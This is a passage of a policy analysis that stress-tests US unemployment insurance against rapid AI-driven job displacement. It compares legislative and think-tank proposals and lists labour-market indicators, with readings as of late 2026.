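The second assumption matters most, so the table also shows the results if displaced workers apply at the same rate as people who lost jobs in 2022, and if almost all of them apply. The recipient counts do not account for processing delays.

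| | As in 2022 | Main case | High take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers who apply | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| Applicants who receive benefits | 59% | 70% | 80% |
| Extra new claims per week | 108,000 | 205,000 | 264,000 |
| Unemployed and on benefits after 12 months | 1.4 million | 3.1 million | 4.5 million |
| Still unemployed after benefits ended | 0.8 million | 1.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Unemployed and never received benefits | 7.8 million | 5.1 million | 2.8 million |
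| Extra cost over the year | $27 billion | $60 billion | $88 billion |

In the main case, fewer than a third of the additional unemployed are receiving benefits at the end of the year, and half have never received any.

**When claims back up.** States would receive about 418,000 claims a week and could process 266,000, so a backlog would form in the first week. It would grow to 900,000 claims by the sixth week, more than three weeks' work, and to almost 2 million after three months. New staff would then need another six months to clear it. The formula in the 2027 budget request would give states about $400 million for the extra work, adding 15 percent to the basic grant, although the average number of recipients would more than double. The processing limits are guesses, but states that already miss the federal target are unlikely to cope with twice as many claims at once.

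The earliest claimants would run out of benefits after 12 weeks in the states with the shortest limits and after 26 weeks in most others. From the seventh month, about 380,000 displaced workers a month would use up their benefits without having found a job. The number of recipients would then stop rising, because as many people would be leaving the rolls as joining them. Anyone who used that number to judge the crisis would think it had levelled off even though unemployment was still climbing.

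Extended Benefits might not start either. The programme's standard trigger requires at least 5 percent of insured workers to be claiming regular benefits, and in the main case only about 3.3 percent would be. States can also adopt a trigger based on a total unemployment rate of 6.5 percent. This trigger would take effect around the fifth month, in time for people with 26 weeks of benefits.

**When trust funds run out.** The extra $60 billion is less than the states' combined reserves, but the weakest funds would not last the year. California would have to borrow from the start, adding about $7 billion to its debt. Connecticut began 2026 with only $150 million and has about 1 percent of the country's jobs, so its fund would run out in the fifth month. A fund like Colorado's would last about eleven months, longer than its solvency level suggests, because taxes keep coming in and unemployment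 builds gradually. These estimates assume steady tax income, which is reasonable for the first year. In Iowa, employers' contributions stayed at about $416 million from 2019 to 2020 while benefits more than tripled from $382 million to $1,254 million, according to the Iowa Legislature's *Unemployment Compensation Trust Fund Solvency*.

The test leaves out the additional jobs that would be lost as laid-off workers spent less, which would add claims. It also leaves out any response from Congress, which would probably extend benefits before unemployment reached 10 percent, as it has in past recessions. States would then have to apply new rules while still working through the backlog.

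### Countries with little unemployment insurance

Elsewhere, many displaced workers would have no claim to file. China's unemployment insurance covers about a third of its workers and pays less than the local minimum wage for up to two years. It does not cover most delivery drivers and rural migrants, or new graduates, who number more than 12 million a year. In the Philippines, well over a million people work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, and unemployment insurance pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months. In low-income countries, almost no unemployed people receive a benefit. Fewer people there work in offices, so AI threatens fewer jobs, and governments depend less on wage taxes. But families would lose income if relatives abroad lost their jobs and stopped sending money home, and governments could offer little beyond emergency cash like Togo's.

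### What fails first in a fast shock and in a slow one

If AI displaced the same 15 million people over ten years instead of one, different parts of the safety net would come under strain. The second column of the table shows this slower case, with all other assumptions the same as in the main case.

| | 15 million displaced in one year | 15 million displaced over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 10% after a year | About 5% |
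| Extra new claims per week | 205,000 | 20,000 |
| Processing backlog | More than three weeks' work by week six | Probably none |
| Displaced workers whose benefits end before they find work | 380,000 a month from month seven | 450,000 a year |
| Extra cost of benefits | $60 billion in the first year | $7 billion a year |
| Trust funds | Weakest run out within months | Total reserves roughly stop growing |

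In a fast shock, claims processing would fail first. Within weeks, even workers who clearly qualified for benefits would be waiting for their money. Freelancers and new graduates would have no cover, as now. The earliest claimants would run out of benefits a few months after the backlog peaked. Empty trust funds would do less immediate damage because federal loans would keep the payments going.

In a slow shock, eligibility rules would fail first. Employers can cut staff gradually by leaving entry-level posts empty and using fewer contractors, but neither contractors nor people looking for a first job can usually claim unemployment benefits. People who lost a covered job would mostly be paid on time, but their benefits would run out after six months, while the labour market looked fairly healthy. Unemployment of 5 percent would not activate Extended Benefits or, in most places, suspend the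 work rules for Medicaid and SNAP. Benefit offices could meet every federal target while the number of people without help kept growing.

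## Whether capacity can be built before it is needed

Governments can write rules in advance that automatically expand aid when unemployment rises, or they can pass emergency laws once the harm is visible. Congress has mostly passed emergency laws. The advantage of waiting is that legislators know what kind of shock they face. In March 2020, Congress could see that freelancers had lost their income and extended aid to them, which no existing automatic rule would have done.

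But emergency aid needs another vote whenever it runs out. Senator Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, says through his office (2024) that extended benefits lapsed after the Great Recession, while unemployment was nearly 10 percent, because the parties were fighting over the renewal. In 2020 Congress left a five-month gap after the extra $600 a week ended. Senate Democrats' *American Workforce Rescue Act Section-by-Section Summary* describes a rule that would have avoided the gap, but Congress did not pass it. The rule would have tied the supplement to each state's unemployment rate, paying $100 a week at 6 percent and $200 at 7 percent, and ended it 13 weeks after the rate fell below 6 percent.

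### Why Extended Benefits start late and stop early

A benefit trigger combines an indicator, a level at which aid starts, a rule for when aid ends, and an amount of aid. The standard trigger for Extended Benefits uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers claiming regular benefits. The rate must reach 5 percent and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the two previous years.

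The programme starts late partly because this indicator misses people who never applied for benefits or have used them up. It therefore stayed below 5 percent throughout the stress test above. States can add a trigger based on total unemployment, but many have hesitated because they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks. Maryland was still considering such a trigger in 2011, two years after Congress agreed to pay the whole cost temporarily. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2011) shows that the state planned to drop the trigger just before the federal money ended.

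Extended Benefits stop early because of the comparison with previous years. Suppose 5.5 percent of a state's insured workers claimed benefits in each of the last two years. The state would qualify this year only if the rate reached 6.6 percent, so it would not qualify at 6 percent, even though a larger share of workers were claiming than before. During the long slump after 2008, Congress let states compare their current rate with three earlier years instead of two. That option and full federal funding both expired at the end of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. A state that stops paying Extended Benefits must also wait 13 weeks before it can start again.

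### The Wyden bill

In October 2026, Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a bill that would replace these triggers. *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) describes the bill as an expansion of his earlier reform plan. That plan had the federal government pay for all the extra weeks and used three-month averages of total unemployment (Office of Senator Bennet, *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary*, 2025). The last column of the table applies the earlier plan's rules to the stress test, in which unemployment rises from 4 to 10 percent in a year.

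| Three-month average unemployment | Extra weeks of benefits | Month of the stress test in which the average gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point above its low of the past year (national rate only) | 13 | 2 |
| 5.5 percent | 13 | 4 |
| 6.5 percent | 26 | 5 |
| 7.5 percent | 39 | 7 |
| 8.5 percent | 52 | 9 |

Payments would begin about a month later, after officials publish the figures. That is early enough for nearly everyone, including people in Florida, whose regular benefits end after 12 weeks. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), the full text of the earlier bill, gives another 13 weeks in states that meet both the half-point and 5.5 percent tests. It also lets people keep drawing their remaining extended benefits for up to six months after the trigger switches off.

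Press reports describe the 2026 bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. In the 2025 version, the 52 weeks came on top of at least 26 regular weeks, for a total of at least 78. The new bill probably works the same way, since its section on extended benefits has the same structure.

The half-point test, which economists call the Sahm rule, can raise false alarms. US unemployment met it in July 2024, but no recession followed. A false alarm here would cost fairly little, because only people who had used up their regular benefits would receive extra weeks. A missed crisis is the greater danger, as with the drought insurance in Malawi. An AI-driven rise in unemployment from 4 to 5 percent over three years would meet none of the tests in the table.

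For a slow shock, the more useful part of the bill is a jobseeker's allowance for people without ordinary coverage, such as freelancers and new graduates. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week for 26 weeks, or longer when unemployment was high. The allowance would cost about $640 million a week if it were claimed by half of the 5.1 million displaced workers who never received benefits in the stress test. Because the amount is flat, states would not have to reconstruct freelancers' past earnings, a step that caused long delays in 2020, but they would still have to check identities.

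The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a new bill, would also require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular unemployment benefits. Weekly payments would replace 75 percent of former pay, up to a cap of at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state where that average is $1,200, a clerk who had earned $900 a week would receive $675. An analyst who had earned $2,300 would receive the minimum cap of $800, which is more than three times Mississippi's current maximum.

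States would have until January 2028 to comply. Many would need new software, and all would need more money, because regular benefits would still come from their trust funds. If the new rules raised the average payment from $465 to $700 a week, the extra cost in the stress test would grow from $60 billion to about $90 billion, more than all the states' reserves combined.

Wyden's bill includes "Transition Wages" for displaced workers who retrain. Blake cites one report of up to 26 additional weeks of support and another of up to two years. Both could be right, since 26 weeks for retraining, added to 26 regular weeks and 52 extended weeks, would make two years in total. Transition Wages are for people displaced by AI, so officials would again have to decide why each applicant lost her job. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of the pending bills by the AI policy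 research organisation GovAI, questions whether anyone can do that reliably.

### Wage insurance and Litan's plan

Unemployment insurance ends when a displaced worker takes a job, even if the new job pays much less. For decades, the economist Robert Litan has wanted to insure people against that loss. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan (2026) proposes a new form of insurance for workers displaced by AI and estimates its cost.

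In the last years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme's wage insurance paid older workers half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. A claims adjuster who earned $60,000 and became a dispatcher on $44,000 would receive $8,000 in the first year, half of the $16,000 difference, and the remaining $2,000 in the second. Her income would be $52,000 in the first year, $46,000 in the second and $44,000 after that.

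The government recovers some of this money if she starts work sooner because of the insurance. Each extra week she works saves about $465 in benefits and, if she pays a fifth of her wages in tax, brings in another $170. The insurance pays for itself if she starts about 16 weeks earlier than she would have without it. If she would have taken the dispatcher's job just as soon anyway, the government spends $10,000 and recovers nothing, although she is still better off. For a million such workers, the insurance would cost $10 billion before any savings.

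Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that the American wage insurance programme more than covered its costs. Anthropic (2026) supports wage insurance but notes that studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. The insurance also relies on employers having vacancies, so it would help least if many jobs disappeared very quickly. Setting it up would probably take about a year, based on the version for workers displaced by trade, which Congress authorised in August 2002 and which opened a year later. Once the insurance was in place, displaced workers would not have to wait for Congress to act.

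### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework matches policies to the severity of disruption, using unemployment as the main measure.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles, and investment accounts for all Americans |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance with an automatic trigger in every state, help for hard-hit industries, and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
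| Above any historical peak | Lasting income support that moves towards the same amount for everyone, with new taxes and possibly a basic income |

The company also wants work to begin now on better statistics, modern benefit systems and a small government unit that would track AI's effects and test whether institutions could cope. This plan does more than any of the others to address the recognition lag. An agency could set up such a unit within months, although new surveys would need a year or two to show a trend.

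The tiers are a planning guide, and nothing would happen automatically when unemployment moved between them. In the stress test, the economy moves from below the first tier to the second in twelve months, so Congress would have to pass the second tier's programmes while the first tier's were still new. Anthropic accepts that the unemployment rate can fail to reflect falling wages and labour force participation, and wants governments to watch those too.

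The proposed investment accounts would give people a stake in AI companies, but Anthropic says they would not cushion job losses in the near term because they need years to grow. Anthropic also expects to phase out some measures from the first two tiers if disruption reaches the third, because those measures tie income more closely to having a job. Wage insurance would stay, with higher limits and longer payments.

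Anthropic has promised $350 million, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for a fellowship programme. That could pay for useful trials, but the extra unemployment benefits alone cost about $60 billion in the stress test.

### Benefits run by unions

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting unions and other certified worker organisations pay unemployment benefits. A worker who lost her job could choose between the state's fund and one run by a union, which would also help her retrain and find work. Her payroll contributions would go to the fund she chose, and the state would transfer enough money to cover her benefits. Employers, workers and the federal government would contribute. Unions in Sweden, Denmark and Finland have long had close ties to unemployment funds.

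The plan could get more people to apply, and sooner, since unemployed people from unionised jobs already apply far more often than others. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and most new funds would start without claims staff, payment software or fraud controls. Government would also need to certify the funds and move money between them and the states. Setting all this up would probably take several years, and the funds would then face the same surges in claims as state offices. Hertel-Fernandez also wants the plan to build up the labour movement, which would lose it Republican votes.

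### Slowing adoption

Governments could also try to give institutions more time. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for AI and work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes would slow the pace at which employers replace people. They could include taxes on automation, longer notice of layoffs or limits on how many workers a firm may replace in a year.

Slowing AI adoption would help every institution, even if nobody knew which occupations AI would affect. In the earlier example of 17 million displaced workers, stretching the main period of adoption from five years to ten would double the time before displacement peaked, from two and a half years to five, and halve the peak, from 3.7 million workers a year to 1.9 million.

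Slowing adoption would make people wait longer for cheaper services and higher output. It would also help only if governments used the time, and Britain took 13 years to organise national help for its coalfields. Economic models differ on whether the gains would be large, as the section on retraining capacity explained. Foreign competition makes adoption harder to slow. If American translation agencies had to keep their staff, their customers could send documents to an agency abroad that was free to cut its own.

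Anthropic would support measures to slow displacement once disruption reached its second tier, which is 10 percent unemployment. It insists that they apply to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. But 10 percent is a late point to start, because employers in the stress test have already displaced 15 million people by then. If the measures started at the half-point rise in unemployment instead, the number would be about 2.5 million.

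Tax credits for keeping workers are a gentler way to slow layoffs, but they waste money on jobs that were never at risk. Suppose an insurer would have dismissed ten of its 40 adjusters but keeps them all because it receives a credit of $5,000 a year for each adjuster. The government pays $200,000 a year to save ten jobs, or $20,000 per job. Anthropic warns that credits can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

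Wyden has proposed a tax on data centres, mainly to raise money for displaced workers. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* reports a rate in the low single digits. If a 3 percent tax raised the price of AI by 3 percent, an employer paying $5,000 a year for software that replaced a $50,000 clerk would pay another $150, which would not save the clerk's job.

### What Congress might pass, and when

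In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8 percent of economists favored support for retraining, but they gave it only a 10 percent chance of being enacted. In an October poll cited by Blake, nearly 80 percent of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. Workers in another poll, described by Fortune (2026), supported wage insurance, free training at community colleges and notice of layoffs.

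The table compares the proposals. The set-up times are rough estimates, counted from the day a law passes and based on dates in the bills and the record of earlier programmes.

| Proposal | Lag it mainly shortens | Time to set up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden: automatic extra weeks | Decision | 2 to 6 months | Draft bill, October 2026 |
| Wyden: higher benefits and wider coverage | Decision | 1 to 2 years | Same bill |
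| Litan: transition insurance | Decision | A year or more | Think-tank proposal |
| Anthropic: tracking unit and statistics | Recognition | Months to 2 years | Company proposal |
| Hertel-Fernandez: union-run benefits | Delivery | Several years | Academic proposal |
| Brakes on adoption | None, but all institutions get more time | A year or more | Various proposals |

Other bills concentrate on training and jobs. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. It would pay for training accounts, limited aid to workers in transition and better labour-market data, which could shorten the recognition lag. It had no cosponsors in late August, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes a September bill from Senator Chris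 Van Hollen of Maryland that would create paid jobs for the long-term unemployed. These jobs would help people whose benefits had run out, but someone would have to organise the work first.

All these bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Wyden already had to do this with his earlier reform, which he introduced in the previous Congress and again in July 2025. The 2025 version got no further than the Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2312 (119th) Bill Overview*.

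Its prospects have improved because Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, which puts Wyden in line to chair that committee. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Democrats could pass some taxes and benefits with a simple majority through the budget process, but President Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026) reports that his administration instead plans to make claimants search for more jobs each week.

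Democrats also disagree among themselves, and had about half a dozen competing plans by August. The best hope of a bipartisan agreement may be a commission led by Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers* reports that the commission will spend a year studying AI and work before making recommendations.

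Even a law passed in mid-2027 would leave little time. The automatic extensions could be ready by the end of that year, but higher regular benefits might not arrive until late 2028, because Wyden's bills have given states 14 to 17 months to meet the new standards. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI takes over most of the additional work during 2028 and 2029.

States can adopt the existing trigger, based on 6.5 percent total unemployment, without waiting for Congress if they are willing to pay half the cost. In the stress test, the trigger would still activate about two months too late for the earliest claimants in Florida.

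## Early signals to track, and their readings in December 2026

Nearly every automatic trigger in these proposals depends on the unemployment rate, which fell in late 2026. November's rate of 4.0 percent was the lowest since January 2025, as Berger notes, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and the government lowered its job counts for September and October by a combined 78,000. The labour force also shrank, which would put participation at roughly 61.8 percent.

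### Full employment or hidden exit

Economists drew opposite conclusions from these figures. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers can add few jobs when most people who want one already have it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" market. Long's view has some support from wages, which rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Employers who are short of staff normally have to raise pay.

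Both readings are possible because the unemployment rate falls by the same amount whether the people who stop looking for work have retired or given up. Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4% — but not because there’s more jobs* (2026) lists retirements and slower immigration among the reasons for the smaller labour force. Ageing alone can lower participation substantially. Suppose 75 percent of adults under 65 and 20 percent of older adults are in the labour force. If the older group grows from 22 to 23 percent of all adults, participation falls from 62.9 to about 62.4 percent, even though the rate within each age group is unchanged.

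Slower immigration reduces both the number of workers and the number of new jobs the economy needs. Berger estimates that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are now enough to keep unemployment steady. Employers added an average of 47,000 a month between September and November, so he treats November's small loss as noise. Labour-force growth also slowed, to 337,000 in the corrected series from more than a million the year before. The Census Bureau's next population estimates, due within weeks, could change that figure again.

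A better test for hidden exit is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. Few people that age are retired or at college, and the measure counts everyone without work, whether or not they are looking for it. The share was 80.7 percent in November, the same as in October. The United States has roughly 130 million people in this age group, so if a million had lost their jobs and given up looking, the share would have dropped by about 0.8 percentage points. A large hidden exit among prime-age workers is therefore unlikely. The measure does not cover displaced workers over 55, who are the most likely to leave the labour force, or new graduates.

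Two other November figures looked worse than they were. The median unemployed person had been searching for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years, and 28 percent of the unemployed had been searching for at least 27 weeks. Berger points out that short-term unemployment has fallen over the past year while longer unemployment has barely changed. For example, if 50 of 200 unemployed people have been searching for a long time and 20 of the others find jobs, the same 50 go from 25 to 28 percent of the unemployed.

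Berger takes this as a sign of an improving market, and for most job seekers it is. But it also means that a year of recovery has done little for people who have been out of work for months, as one would expect if some of their occupations were shrinking. The number of long-term unemployed, about 1.9 million in November, is therefore a more useful signal than their share.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

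The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026, from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. It found no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations.

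The 19 percent figure is the gap between the exposed and less exposed groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap would leave the exposed group with 89. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which is the first stage of the sequence Amodei predicted. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do the task themselves.

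The gap has widened since the economists first reported it in August 2025. In the November version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a gap of 16 percent after adjusting for events that affect a whole firm, such as the loss of a large customer. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and when they account for remote work and the rise in interest rates after 2022.

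Other checks weaken the evidence that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the economists adjust for education, and it is larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI, which fits Gimbel's suspicion that something else started it. The economists call their results early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

*Labor Market Impacts of AI*, a March 2026 Anthropic study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found a weaker version of the same pattern. It used the government's monthly household survey, which interviews the same people several times, to see how often 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs. These young workers entered highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower after the release of ChatGPT than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no such drop.

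If employers are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in June, July and August 2026. Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared that summer with earlier ones. They found no unusual increase, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

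Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Including these "sidelined" graduates added almost two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the adjusted rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that young people are leaving the labor force without showing up in the unemployment rate.

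The payroll study and the graduate study can both be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment among young people is lower in an occupation exposed to AI, but the graduate isn't unemployed.

### Unemployment, claims and pay among all workers

For workers of all ages, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment in the occupations where people most often use AI with unemployment in those where they hardly use it. Their measure of an occupation's exposure is roughly:

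exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time spent on the task × weight)

A task has a weight of 1 if people at work have Claude do it, one half if they use Claude for help, and 0 if they rarely use Claude for it or AI could not speed it up much. Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of her time entering records, which Claude can do alone, 30 percent writing letters with Claude's help, and 30 percent dealing with visitors. Her occupation's exposure is 40 percent plus half of 30 percent, or 55 percent. Computer programmers had the highest score, 75 percent, and data entry workers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero.

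Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI had risen slightly relative to workers with no exposure, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. McCrory's July review, which used newer data, also found no worsening for exposed workers relative to unexposed ones.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. A quarter of the US labour force is about 43 million people, so AI could have put around 400,000 of them out of work without the study detecting it. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 190,000 jobs lost to AI over a year would be well below that limit. So the study rules out a sudden white-collar collapse, but not displacement on the scale of the first year of Anthropic's substantial scenario.

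The Budget Lab at Yale looks instead at the mix of occupations, reasoning that any major effect of AI would change which jobs people do. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, the lab's October 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that occupations were shifting in line with AI's arrival. Because the method covers the whole workforce, it is better suited to finding large changes than a drop in hiring among people in their early twenties, who hold a small share of all jobs.

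Unemployment insurance claims give a more direct view of layoffs. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts the state's new claims each month by how exposed the claimant's occupation is to AI. Up to May 2026, it shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. However, claims from graduates in those occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, as did claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so AI may not be the cause.

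In the latest readings, for September, the three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell from about 52,200 to 49,900. Claims also fell, from 71,800 to 65,300, by a measure based on how people actually use AI.

By contrast, *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a European Central Bank study, found a large difference in employment growth between American occupations. It grouped them by the risk that AI will replace workers instead of helping them. Programmers and computer science teachers do work that AI can handle about equally well, but the teachers' risk is lower because AI complements more of what they do. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 percent in high-risk occupations and grew by 13 percent in low-risk ones. After adjusting for differences between industries, Moder and Pommer put the gap in growth at about 15 percentage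 points.

Only part of that gap can come from generative AI, because ChatGPT appeared almost halfway through the period. Moder and Pommer found that the gap grew faster after its release, and they point out that AI also includes older software such as machine translation. But they did not measure whether employers had adopted AI. An occupation can also grow slowly because people leave for better jobs, so a gap in employment growth does not show how many workers were displaced.

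Researchers agree even less about pay. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect on wages. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found weaker real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment, the reverse of the payroll study's findings. Wage growth was weakest among the lowest-paid workers, who had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be those raises coming to an end. But if employers are holding down pay instead of cutting jobs, few of the signals officials usually watch will change.

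### Why the studies disagree

The same staffing change can produce different but correct results in different measures. Suppose an insurer stops hiring junior claims handlers, moves ten experienced ones to its sales team and dismisses two. The payroll study would record fewer young people in an exposed occupation, and the European Central Bank's method would record at least 12 fewer jobs in that occupation. An unemployment study would record at most two more unemployed people, and the California tracker would count them only if they applied for benefits.

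The starting date also matters. A comparison that begins in 2019 includes the pandemic, which changed office work and restaurant work very differently. One that begins in 2022 starts near the top of a hiring boom, so technology employment was likely to look worse afterwards even without AI.

The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI, because most jobs that people can do from home also consist of tasks AI can do. Employers may prefer experienced staff when nobody is in the office to train a beginner. Moder and Pommer cite work by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler that questions the payroll findings for this reason, and Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still find a gap after adjusting for remote work. The dispute is still open, but only over why hiring of young people is weak.

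### Asking workers whether AI took their job

Researchers can also ask workers directly. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), he reports that about 3 percent had lost a job to AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) adds that about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

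The YouGov survey's figure of 3 percent is probably too high. Applied to the 164 million Americans with jobs, it comes to 4.9 million people. The official survey found 7.4 million workers displaced for any reason in 2023–25, of whom about 5.0 million had jobs again by January 2026. If both surveys were right, AI would have caused most of the displacement among people who are now back in work. The YouGov survey covers seven more months and may include freelancers who lost clients, but these differences are unlikely to explain a figure that high. The estimate also rests on fewer than 40 people who answered yes.

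Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports that only 1 percent of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey gave AI or automation as the reason. At the usual rate of 2.5 million displaced workers a year, that would be 25,000 people, compared with about 1.4 million a year in the YouGov survey. Workers often don't know why they were laid off. Many of Gallup's respondents blamed restructuring or the elimination of their role, and AI may have been behind some of those decisions without their knowing. Others may blame AI for a layoff that had nothing to do with it.

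### Signals and levels for concern

No single indicator can identify AI displacement, so officials would need to follow several that reflect different parts of it. The first table lists nine, with the approximate delay of each.

| Signal | What it detects | How late it arrives | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | Employers who stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone | About two months | Interest rates, remote work, a larger supply of graduates |
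| Unemployment in exposed occupations | Displaced workers who are still searching | About a month, plus time for analysis | A slump in one industry, such as technology |
| Number of people unemployed for at least 27 weeks | Workers who cannot find a new job | At least six months after the layoff | Recession; it also falls when people give up |
| Prime-age employment and participation | Exit that the unemployment rate hides | Usually a week after the month ends | Illness, childcare, immigration |
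| Benefit recipients compared with unemployed people | Unemployed people without cover | Two to five weeks | New state rules, more people quitting or entering the market |
| Benefits exhausted | Job searches that outlast the insurance | Three to eight months after the layoff | Recession, shorter state limits |
| First payments made on time | Overloaded benefit offices | One to two months, longer for unpaid claims | Staff cuts, fraud checks, new software |
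| Disability applications | Lasting exit, mainly of older workers | Often a year or more after the layoff | Ageing, new medical rules |
| Tax receipts from wages | Lower total pay, including pay cuts and unfilled posts | Days for federal receipts | Tax changes, bonuses, inflation |

The second table gives the latest readings and the levels that should cause concern. Levels marked "judgement" are the author's own, and no published study supports them.

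| Signal | Latest reading | Level for concern | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed occupations | 19 percent gap (June 2026) | 25 percent, or a clear gap among experienced workers | Judgement |
| Unemployment in exposed occupations | No clear relative rise (July 2026) | A relative rise of 1 point; a doubling from 3 to 6 percent would match the Great Recession | Sourced: Anthropic |
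| Long-term unemployed | 1.9 million (November 2026) | 2.4 million while payrolls are growing | Judgement |
| Prime-age employment | 80.7 percent (November 2026) | A fall of 1 point in a year without a recession | Judgement |
| Recipients per 100 unemployed | 24 (February 2026) | Unemployment up half a point in a year with no more recipients | Judgement |
| Benefits exhausted per 100 new recipients | 34 (projection for fiscal year 2026) | 40 while unemployment is below 5 percent | Judgement |
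| First payments on time | 83 percent (2025) | Below 87 percent; 67 percent would match spring 2020 | Sourced: federal target and auditors |
| Disability applications | Official counts omit why applicants lost their jobs | Up 10 percent in a year among people over 50 | Judgement |
| Tax receipts from wages | Hourly pay up 3.0 percent, prices up 3.7 percent (November 2026) | Two points slower growth than national income for a year, with no tax cut | Judgement |

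The judgements are rough, but they are based partly on arithmetic. A one-point fall in the prime-age employment rate is about 1.3 million people, roughly half the number employers displace in a normal year. If wages make up 60 percent of national income and grow two percentage points more slowly than total income, their share falls by a little over one point in a year. That is a small change, but it would be serious if it continued for five years.

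States have already passed one of these levels by making too few first payments on time, although hardly anyone attributes the delays to AI. Florida also passed the level for benefit recipients in 2025, when its unemployment rate rose by almost a percentage point while the number of recipients fell. These readings show that the system could handle little strain from displacement, but not that displacement has begun.

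The speed of the shock would determine which signals change first. In the one-year stress test, new unemployment claims almost double at once, so the shock would be obvious without a sophisticated study. In the ten-year test, they rise by less than a tenth. Hiring of young workers and the number of workers exhausting their benefits would then be more informative, and disability applications might confirm the problem years later.

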